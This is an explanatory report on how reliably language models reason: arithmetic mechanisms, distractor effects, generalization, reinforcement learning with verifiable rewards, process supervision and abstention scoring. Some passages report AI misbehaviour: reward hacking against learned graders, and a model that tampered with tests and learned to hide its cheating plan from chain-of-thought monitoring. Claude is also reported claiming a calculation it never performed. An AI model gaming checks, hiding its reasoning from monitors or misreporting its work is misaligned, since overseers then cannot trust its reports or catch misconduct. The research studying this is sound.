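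The researchers then looked for the cause of wrong answers and found that the model's rules supported the right answer less strongly in the sums it got wrong. They had suspected that too few rules applied to these sums, but slightly more applied to them than to the others. Some rules also had gaps. For example, a rule for sums whose first number is even covers most even numbers but misses 226.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, combines two calculations to add 36 and 59 without written steps. One estimates the size of the answer while the other works out the last digit, and together they give 95.

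A procedure like this can be accurate for small numbers and usually wrong for large ones. Suppose the model estimates the sum, then answers with the nearest number that has the right last digit. It will be right if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Suppose also that estimates are typically off by up to 3%, a figure used only for illustration because Anthropic gives none. For 36 + 59, the error is at most about 3, so the model would answer 95, which is correct. For 3,642 + 5,917, which makes 9,559, the error could be as large as 287, so the answer would still end in 9 but would usually be wrong. Column addition has no such limit because every column needs the same small operation, although longer sums do give the solver more chances to slip.

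When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of calculating. A model's correct description of a rule is therefore not good evidence that the model used that rule.

These results apply mainly to immediate answers, because a model that writes out its working can add the columns one at a time. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which hides the digits that column methods depend on. They note that models that read each digit separately might work differently. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what a model calculates, even for short prompts.

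### A more general adding mechanism

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found something closer to a general method. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that does addition with numbers, days and months. When someone asks which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

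The mechanism represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, which can each be pictured as a position on a circle. To add 6 and 8, it finds the remainder for each circle separately:

- Divided by 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- Divided by 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- Divided by 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the position on the largest circle narrows these to 14. Goodfire suspects that the model needs the smaller circles because it can't place a number precisely on the largest one. If so, the mechanism resembles Claude's, which combines a rough size with an exact last digit.

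When Goodfire changed the mechanism's output, the month in the model's answer changed too, so the model uses the mechanism. But Goodfire had to make the signals many times stronger than normal to get this effect, and it calls its account incomplete.

This finding and the bag of heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that responds to even numbers looks like an isolated rule when studied alone, but it could also be the part of a larger method that handles remainders after division by 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these circular features but argue that they are only part of the mechanism. Reliability depends more on where a method fails than on whether it counts as an algorithm. Using the same neurons for numbers and months shows that a method extends to new subjects, but it may still fail on larger numbers. With only the four circles above,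 for example, a model could not tell 14 from 114.

### Where a distractor does its damage

School word problems need more than arithmetic, because the solver first has to decide what to calculate. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math Reasoning*, argue that models do this in a definite order. They use the duck-egg problem as their example:

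1. Schema abstraction removes the story. A quantity x arrives each day, y and z are used up, and the rest sells at price u.
2. Operation planning settles on the calculation (x − y − z) × u.
3. Operand binding fills in the numbers, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. Computation produces 18.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from late 2024 with 80 layers. At each layer, they trained simple classifiers to detect different kinds of information in the model's internal values just before the answer. The classifiers detected names from the story with 78% accuracy before layer 22 and with close to chance accuracy after it. The numbers became detectable at layer 40 and the final answer near the end.

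A classifier could not detect the plan itself, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes instead used pairs of problems that differ by one operation, like the original duck-egg problem and the version in which Janet uses two eggs for a hair mask. They ran the longer problem and, at a chosen layer, replaced the model's internal values for the question with those from the shorter problem. Replacing them before layer 22 had the full effect on the answer, but by layer 36 the effect had fallen to only about a fifth of that. Between those layers, the model must therefore have taken its plan from the question.

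Qu and Gomes then used the same technique to find where distractors cause mistakes. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so they made their own, along with two kinds of harmless addition for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models wrote a reasoning chain.

| Sentence added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
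| Harmless remark without a number | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Harmless remark with the distractor's number | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distractor | 78.0 | 55.6 |

The extra length did almost no harm. A stray number did some, and a number that seemed relevant did the most.

Qu and Gomes took 346 pairs in which Llama solved the version with a harmless number but failed the one with the distractor. Replacing the model's values for the question with those from the harmless version fully restored the preference for the right answer up to layer 22, but had only a tenth of that effect by layer 36. By then the distractor had spoiled the plan. If the model had only mixed up its numbers, the replacement should have kept working until about layer 40, as it did for pairs of problems that differed only in their numbers. In the duck-egg problem, a remark that two of the eggs are small would lead the model to plan an extra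 subtraction and carry it out correctly, giving 14 dollars.

Between layers 23 and 36, the researchers identified 297 attention heads that influenced whether the model started to use the distractor. Of these, 163 made this more likely and 134 made it less likely. On ordinary problems that the model normally solved, switching off all 297 cut accuracy from 100% to 2%, while switching off the same number of heads from other layers left it at 98%. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, judged that 91% of the sampled failures with the 297 heads off were planning mistakes, compared with 10% with the other heads off.

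Doubling the output of the 134 heads that pushed against the distractor corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%, so some of the failures were probably so close to being right that almost any change could correct them. Doubling the 163 heads that pushed towards the distractor still corrected 33%, so the heads don't divide neatly into helpful and harmful ones. The best improvement over random heads was 32 percentage points in Llama, 15 in Gemma and less in Qwen-2.5-14B. These figures cover only problems the models had got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers the same change would make wrong.

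This evidence counts against the view that models solve word problems only by matching surface patterns. Llama seems to have an orderly procedure with a weak stage. Qu and Gomes took the idea of stages from psychologists' accounts of how people solve such problems, so the fragility doesn't necessarily come from solving them differently than people do. A calculator can fix only some of the errors, because correct arithmetic doesn't correct a wrong plan.

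### Beyond the training examples

To test how far a learned procedure extends, researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on, and they can't know this for a commercial model. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models from scratch on an artificial task with two operations on strings of letters. One rotates each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other shifts the whole string one place to the left, moving the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required applying operations in sequence, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

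The models got everything right when tested on sequences from their training. The table shows their results on new sequences of familiar operations.

| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Right intermediate step (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate twice; rotate, then shift; shift, then rotate | Shift twice | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate, then shift | Shift, then rotate | 0 | 100 |

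In the first row, every training sequence that began with a shift continued with a rotation. A model that has learned this habit will correctly turn APPLE into PPLEA, but then rotate the letters to get CCYRN instead of shifting again to get PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to the model imitating the most similar sequence in training. In the second row, the same habit leads the model to write the intermediate step for the wrong order, but it still reaches the right answer, CCYRN, by luck, because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

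Changing the length of the strings was just as disruptive. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and often added or removed letters to get back to four. However, further training on a new sequence, amounting to only about 0.015% of the data, was enough for the models to learn it quickly. They seem to have had the necessary skills but could not recombine them without an example.

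Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In simplified form, their theorem is

test error ≤ training error + 2B × d + a term for sampling error.

B is the largest possible error on a problem, and the distance d, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the probabilities of problems differ between training and testing. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a larger distance allows more errors but doesn't require them. When the test consists entirely of sequences that never occurred in training, d is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem is then compatible with anything from perfect performance to complete failure, so it can't explain the failures in the table, and the case against models depends on the experiments.

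One objection is that these were toy models, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and no knowledge beyond the task. The paper now also reports similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, which Zhao and colleagues trained further on the same kind of data. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because both models are small by current standards, and narrow training on two operations could teach a rigid habit to a model that would follow the rules if they were explained plainly.

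The claim is also hard to test on the strongest models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question lies from a commercial model's training data, so any correct answer could mean that the data contained something similar. In their example, a Gemini model works out that 1776 was a leap year and then concludes that it was a normal year. The Decoder reports in *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic over pattern imitation* that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same question correctly, which could reflect either better reasoning or wider training.

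OpenAI's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem is better evidence against a strict version of the claim, because the answer to an open problem can't have been in the training text. The solution may have combined familiar techniques in a new way, but the toy models failed at that kind of combination.

### What people can fall back on

People have at least three aids that could make their procedures more reliable: explicit rules, a sense of when they are lost, and records outside their heads.

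An explicit rule covers cases the learner has never seen. To add 55,555 and 44,445, the solver has to carry a one from the units column through every other column. Among random pairs of numbers with up to five digits, this happens about 4.5 times in 100,000. A procedure fitted to examples could get every such sum wrong and still score over 99.99% on a random test. Someone who knows how to carry needs no practice on these sums, and anyone else who knows the rule can check the result column by column.

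But people who know a rule don't always use it, as those who took 798 for an odd number showed. Models can also state rules, and a model that writes out its working may follow the rule it has stated. Even so, models that were given the method for the Tower of Hanoi still failed on large puzzles.

It is harder to compare how well people and models sense that they are lost. People who failed while thinking aloud often gave signs of feeling lost. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but there was no internal trace of one. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku does have an internal signal that tracks what information it has, at least about people. It declines questions about people by default, and recognising a famous name switches that default off. The default can also switch off when the name is familiar but the model has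 no other information about the person, and the model then makes something up. So models have some ability to detect their own ignorance, but it depends on familiarity and not directly on whether the answer is right.

A model uses its reasoning chain partly as a person uses pen and paper, but the chain is a less dependable record in one respect. According to Song and colleagues, earlier information interferes with retrieving later updates much more in models than in people. If Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs on Monday and a later line corrects this to 18, a model is more likely than a person to keep using 16.

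Song and colleagues report the view that people build their basic mental skills by acting in the world and seeing what happens, whereas models learn passively from text. Reinforcement learning now gives reasoning models some feedback too, but rewarding only the final answer can leave a faulty procedure in place.

### Human procedures are learned too

None of this shows that a procedure is unreliable because it is learned. People also learn arithmetic, and they can learn it wrongly. Children often subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 226 − 68 comes to 242 instead of 158. This method works whenever each upper digit is at least as large as the one below it, as in the problems beginners practise on. Like the toy models, these children have learned a procedure that works on the kind of problem they trained on but fails on others. Song and colleagues also trace part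 of language models' bias to human errors in the training text.

Learning from examples can still produce a general method. Nikankin and colleagues cite studies in which small specialised models developed proper algorithms for binary arithmetic and for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They note that it is unclear whether large general-purpose models do the same, and Goodfire's adding mechanism is only a partial answer.

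The argument is more useful for predicting where models will fail than for showing that they fail more than people. It is best supported when a model answers immediately and the task is a rare version of a common one, has an unlikely answer or involves numbers of an unusual size. It is weaker for models that write out their steps, since the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared in o1. When a model writes and runs a program, the risk is instead that it chooses the wrong calculation. Distractors caused errors in Llama at the stage of choosing the calculation.

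Claims about human reliability need similar qualification. An accountant's figures are reliable largely because the rules are public, the working is on paper and a colleague can check it. An adult adding in their head has none of this, and may also rely on a rough estimate and a last digit. A fair test would give people and current models the same coded messages, with rare shifts and unlikely sentences, once with space to write out the steps and once without. If people also did worse on unlikely sentences, a bias towards common answers would be a weakness they share with models.

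## How do developers train models to reason more reliably?

Much of the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models checks only the final answer, because answers are much easier to check than chains of reasoning. A teacher who reads a child's working can spot and correct a faulty rule, such as always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, but this training has no equivalent step. Developers have tried to make up for this by grading intermediate steps, training models to criticise their own proofs, choosing problems on which shortcuts fail, and penalising wrong answers more heavily than admissions of ignorance.

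### Rewarding the final answer

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. DeepSeek used one to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, which compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another:

1. The model writes a group of chains for the same problem. R1-Zero wrote 16.
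2. A program rewards each chain, in the simplest case with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R1-Zero also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format.
3. The software calculates each chain's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

4. Training makes the tokens of a chain more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap on the size of each update, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, keep the changes gradual.

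Suppose a model writes eight chains for the duck-egg problem and two of them reach the correct answer, 18. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each chain that reaches 18 has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a chain gets the same advantage. One of the chains that reach 18 might contain the steps 16 − 3 = 12, 12 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The errors in the first two steps cancel, so training makes both false equations more probable. Another chain might correctly calculate that nine eggs are left but give nine as its answer, in which case training makes its correct subtraction less probable.

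Much of this unfairness averages out over many problems. Errors seldom cancel each other, so chains with false equations usually end in wrong answers, and training makes them less likely overall. A shortcut that nearly always gives the right answer is harder to remove because it is nearly always rewarded.

With this method, the model also learns nothing from a problem when all eight chains are right or all eight are wrong, because no chain did better than the others. So it can't learn anything directly from a problem it never solves.

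Outcome rewards have still raised accuracy a great deal. In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning chains grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. It also mixed English and Chinese within a chain, which made its reasoning hard to read.

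### New ability or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or just makes it use its existing ones more often. They call the training RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

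1 − (1 − p)^k.

An invented example shows how training can raise accuracy and reduce the number of solvable problems at the same time.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before training than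 after it. When Yue and colleagues ran the training themselves, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the scores of the original models. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one correct chain for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. These samples are small, but the pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

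*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and a correct chain of thought, and argues that the training does promote correct reasoning when measured this way. The argument seems plausible given the averaging described above, though CoT-Pass@K requires a reliable way to judge chains of thought.

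Later work suggests that training teaches models to solve some problems but makes them lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Restricting training updates to the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly found that training was safest on problems where right answers were already fairly common, and could harm performance on problems that the model rarely solved. Its remedy is to keep the model's behaviour on those rarely solved problems close to what it was before training.

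The two sides may also mean different things by a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small sub-tasks, which then combine into solutions that the model could not produce before. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 60% of the time, it would complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so even in a batch of 256 attempts, all would almost always fail. If training on shorter tasks raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would complete the long task 36% of the time. Completing the task would be a new ability in practice, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

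Other evidence suggests a shallower change. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the result depends on how close the model was to solving the task before training. This view fits most of the findings better than either extreme.

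The dispute has limited bearing on reliability. A user usually asks a question once, so raising a model's success rate from 10% to 90% makes it far more reliable, even if it could always have found the answer given enough attempts. The loss of rare solutions matters more to researchers who sample thousands of attempts at an open problem. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

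Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a small model learns from reasoning chains written by a stronger one, extended the range of problems the small model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's chains solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts. Distillation passes on the stronger model's methods, but it only works if a stronger model already exists.

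### Paying people to grade steps

Process supervision grades the intermediate steps as well as the answer, so it could penalise the chain with two cancelling errors. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers alone, using GSM8K. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but making the steps reliable required feedback on steps or a learned grader that imitated it. Among solutions with right answers, the best method reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

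In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They used it to choose among many solutions to each problem, and the chosen solutions were right for 78% of a sample of problems from the MATH benchmark. A grader trained only on final answers chose correct solutions less often. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones, but the labels are still expensive because few people can judge a step in an advanced proof, and they need time to do it.

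A learned grader is cheaper, but it only estimates whether a step is good. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a high score, which may include text that the grader rates too highly. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this problem, known as reward hacking, as a reason for using no learned graders on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek needed them for qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can check, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

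### Letting a program check the steps

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method they call verifiable process supervision, which requires neither human labels nor learned graders. It works where a program can check the intermediate claims as well as the answer. They tested it mainly on chess, because a chess engine can evaluate any position.

They first trained models on 10,000 synthetic chains in a fixed format. Each chain goes through three possible moves and states what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. It then picks a move. Because each claim appears in a predictable place, a simple program can extract it. During reinforcement learning, the model earns

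total reward = reward for format + reward for the move + reward for the claims.

The reward for a claimed win rate falls gradually as the error grows. If the engine gives a move an 87% chance of winning and the model claims 82%, the 5-point error earns about half the credit, and a 10-point error would earn none. The model gets a further reward for picking the move to which it gave the highest win rate. The software also gives more weight to the kinds of claim that the model is worst at. Claims about check soon became easy, so their share of the claim reward fell from 14% to the minimum of 5%, while the share for predictions of how play would continue rose to 24%.

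The table compares two models after the initial examples alone, and after further training with or without rewards for claims.

| Model | Training | Best move chosen (%) | Average error in win rate (points) | Picked its own top-rated move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Examples only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move only | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for move and claims | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
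| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move only | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for move and claims | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis much worse. Adding rewards for claims improved the analysis and kept the gain in accuracy, but hardly improved the choice of moves any further. In this test, better steps did not lead to noticeably better answers.

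The damage from outcome rewards may look worse in the table than it was. Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, and they observed that models trained only on moves sometimes stopped giving win rates. These models weren't necessarily reasoning less clearly, but their chains were less useful to anyone who wanted to know why they had chosen a move.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the written analysis affected the choice of move. When they altered the win rates in the analysis so that the moves ranked in a different order, the model picked a different move in 93.6% of positions after training with rewards for claims, compared with 41.5% after training on the move alone. When they replaced the move named in the analysis's conclusion, the answer changed in 83.6% of positions after the first kind of training and 57.8% after the second. The improvement is unsurprising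 because the first kind directly rewarded models for following their own win rates, but it shows that training can make the written analysis more faithful.

The method also worked on GSM8K with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the final answer matched the chain's conclusion in only 62.1% of cases, down from 82.1%. With rewards for steps, accuracy was 76.3%, the match rose to 88.9%, and the share of true equations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. The equation check covers only part of step validity. It would catch 16 − 3 = 12, but it would accept the useless sum 3 + 4 + 16 = 23 from the *Quiet-STaR* chain because the arithmetic is right.

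Checking the claims added only about 3% to training time, mainly because Kim and colleagues had run the chess engine in advance. The main limit is that few subjects have an equivalent of a chess engine. No program can check whether every step of a historical explanation or a medical judgement is sound.

### Training a model to check its own proofs

Proofs in ordinary mathematical language fall between arithmetic and medical judgement. They are either right or wrong, but there is no simple program to tell which. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses trained models to fill this gap:

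1. A verifier learns from proofs that experts have scored. It lists the faults in a proof and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. A second model checks the verifier. Without this check, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults that supposedly justify it. The second model judges whether the faults are real, and its verdict becomes part of the verifier's reward.
3. A proof writer produces a proof and then an assessment of it. Its reward depends on both the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the assessment.
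4. As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find. The researchers therefore run the verifier many times on difficult proofs and use the combined results as new training material for it.

The reward for an accurate assessment is meant to stop the writer from claiming that a flawed proof is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that three-quarters of the writer's reward comes from the proof and one-quarter from the assessment. The writer earns 0 if it calls a worthless proof perfect, 0.25 if it assesses that proof accurately, and 1 if it writes a correct proof and assesses it accurately. It therefore earns the most by finding and fixing any faults before it finishes.

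The resulting model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The system also used a lot of computation when answering to write and check many candidate proofs, so these results don't show how much the training contributed. The problems had also been public for months. The proof writer, the verifier and the check on the verifier are all language models, so they can still miss the same errors.

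### Problems on which shortcuts fail

Another approach keeps the outcome reward and changes the problems. Suppose four of a model's eight chains solve the duck-egg problem soundly, and the other four use the shortcut of subtracting every number of eggs that Janet uses up. All eight get 18, so training has no effect. On the version with the parrot, only the sound chains reach the right answer. They get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so training favours the sound method without anyone reading the steps.

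A model could still learn a new shortcut, such as ignoring any sentence about an animal's food. Training would need to include versions where a similar sentence matters, and testing would need to use kinds of change that weren't in the training.

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings. Experts wrote 800 multiple-choice questions that included misleading changes, such as an event that one character doesn't see. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 scored 87% to 88% on an easier public test but below 61% on the new questions, while human experts scored nearly 90%.

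Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 700 of the questions. They rewarded correct answers, and also rewarded reasoning that went through four stages in order (noticing social cues, interpreting them, working out goals and choosing a response), based each stage on the story and avoided repetition. GPT-4o judged the order of the stages, and a trained grader judged their content. After training, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on all eight tests of social reasoning, six of which came from outside the training material. Qwen3-8B did better overall than R1.

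The gains on the six outside tests suggest that the models learned more than the tricks in the training questions. But the main comparison combines difficult questions with graded steps, so it doesn't show how much the altered questions contributed. Only 100 of the new questions remained for testing, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Implicit to Explicit*, instead targeted the stage of a solution where mistakes begin. They had GPT-4o classify small models' errors on school mathematics, and it attributed over 90% of them to misunderstanding how the quantities in a problem were related. This fits Qu and Gomes's finding that distractors mostly cause errors in the plan, not the arithmetic. Wang and Zhang therefore trained models to write only the first planning step, without its result. For the duck-egg problem, this might be "add the eggs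 that Janet eats to the eggs she bakes with".

This raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on the two sets of problems used for training and 4.6 points on other sets, compared with training on full solutions. It also used over 80% fewer training tokens. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of problems the models had not trained on. The trained models learned from solutions or first steps they had written themselves for GSM8K problems.

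| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | Trained on full solutions | Trained on first steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 72.1 | 62.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.0 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 83.0 |

Training on full solutions gave Qwen2.5-7B no benefit on unfamiliar problems, which suggests that it had mainly learned the style of GSM8K solutions. For two of the three models, putting worked examples in the prompt worked better than either kind of training. Some of the apparent gain from training may therefore arise because the untrained models' prompts didn't bring out what they could already do.

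### Making it worthwhile to abstain

Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rewards confident mistakes, and that tests should instead state a confidence threshold t and score answers accordingly:

- A right answer earns 1.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
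- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).

One scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. If it is only 70% sure, its expected score falls to 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

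Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for tests, but it could also be used for training rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which two are right, three are wrong and three are "I don't know". With an ordinary outcome reward, abstaining has the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58. With the penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the average reward is −0.875, and the advantages become +1.11 for a right answer, +0.52 for abstaining and −1.26 for a wrong answer. Because abstaining now has a positive advantage, training makes the model more likely to abstain on this problem.

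The advantage of abstaining changes sign at the right point, when 75% of the attempted answers are right. Below that, the average reward is negative, so abstaining has a positive advantage. With six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, training would discourage abstaining.

Abstaining makes a model's remaining answers more trustworthy if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't help the model solve more problems. If a distractor leads the model to the same wrong plan every time, it may be confident in its wrong answer. Training on such problems would penalise the error, but a model could respond by abstaining on anything unusual, including problems it could have solved. Developers would therefore have to report how often a model abstains alongside how often it is right.

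### Better reasoning or better-looking reasoning?

When a model's reasoning is graded during training, the model can raise its score by making the reasoning look better. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing their chess checks with a learned judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored each reasoning chain for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The model picked up an informal style of thinking out loud, full of doubts and questions, which the judge may have scored as careful reasoning. Two other judges rated its reasoning below that of the model trained with the chess engine. One of them, GPT-4o, gave it 2.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for the engine-trained model. Training with the learned judge was also about 25% slower.

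Grading a model's chains of thought can also teach it to hide bad behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat by tampering with the tests. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat in its chain of thought. When the researchers penalised it for revealing the plan, it learned to leave the plan out and often went on cheating. They recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought, so that people can still use them to notice misbehaviour.

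DeepSeek partly followed this principle with R1. It graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but it checked the chain as well for harmful content. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping each chain in one language, which made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Grading a chain can improve more than its style. The chess models' claims became more accurate, and changing those claims changed the models' moves, which a purely cosmetic improvement would not explain. The result seems to depend mostly on what the grader checks. A chess engine checks a claim against the position on the board, whereas a language model that grades for clarity can reward style alone.

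Grading a model's reasoning steps gives a developer some control over how it reasons, but it makes the chain of thought weaker evidence of what the model would have done without a grader. A developer who wants to use the chain to catch cheating therefore has a reason to leave it ungraded, even if grading would make the model better at mathematics.

### Which methods improve robustness?

Most of these studies report accuracy on a fixed set of problems, which doesn't establish robustness. The evidence that training improves both accuracy and robustness is strongest for outcome rewards, though that evidence is indirect. Sinha and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on no longer made more mistakes after a history of wrong answers, and McCoy and colleagues found that the performance gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared in o1. The models in both studies also wrote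 much longer chains of reasoning, so the effect of the training can't be separated from the effect of writing more.

Kim and colleagues tested robustness by changing the instructions in the prompt. They removed reminders about chess, and then let the models reason in any format. The accuracy of the model trained with rewards for claims fell from 54.2% to 52.2% after the first change and 49.4% after the second. The model trained only on moves was less accurate under every prompt, falling from 51.8% to 50.4% and then 47.7%. Kim and colleagues say that rewarding claims reduced the loss, but by these figures it did not make the model more robust, since its losses of 2.0 and 4.8 points were slightly larger than the other model's 1.4 and 4.1.

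Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. The model scored 62.4% before training, 53.5% after training on its own full solutions and 64.4% after training on first steps. Training on full solutions therefore seems to have made this model worse at handling new numbers, while training on first steps did not. *Social-R1* offers evidence that a skill carries over to other tests, which is related to robustness but doesn't show whether a model stays accurate when a particular story changes. The proof scores of *DeepSeekMath-V2* measure only accuracy.

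Making a model more faithful to its written reasoning may make it less robust to errors in that reasoning. The chess model that followed altered win rates in 93.6% of positions would presumably also follow its own incorrect win rates. Many of the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from a wrong step because they didn't simply build on it. A model that relies on its written steps also needs to recognise when one of them is false, and rewarding it for agreeing with its own reasoning doesn't teach it to do so.

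## What checks make reasoning more reliable when a model is in use?

Models still make mistakes after such training, and most users can't retrain a commercial model. But users can ask the model the same question several times, ask it to check its answer, have other models or programs check the answer, or check it themselves.

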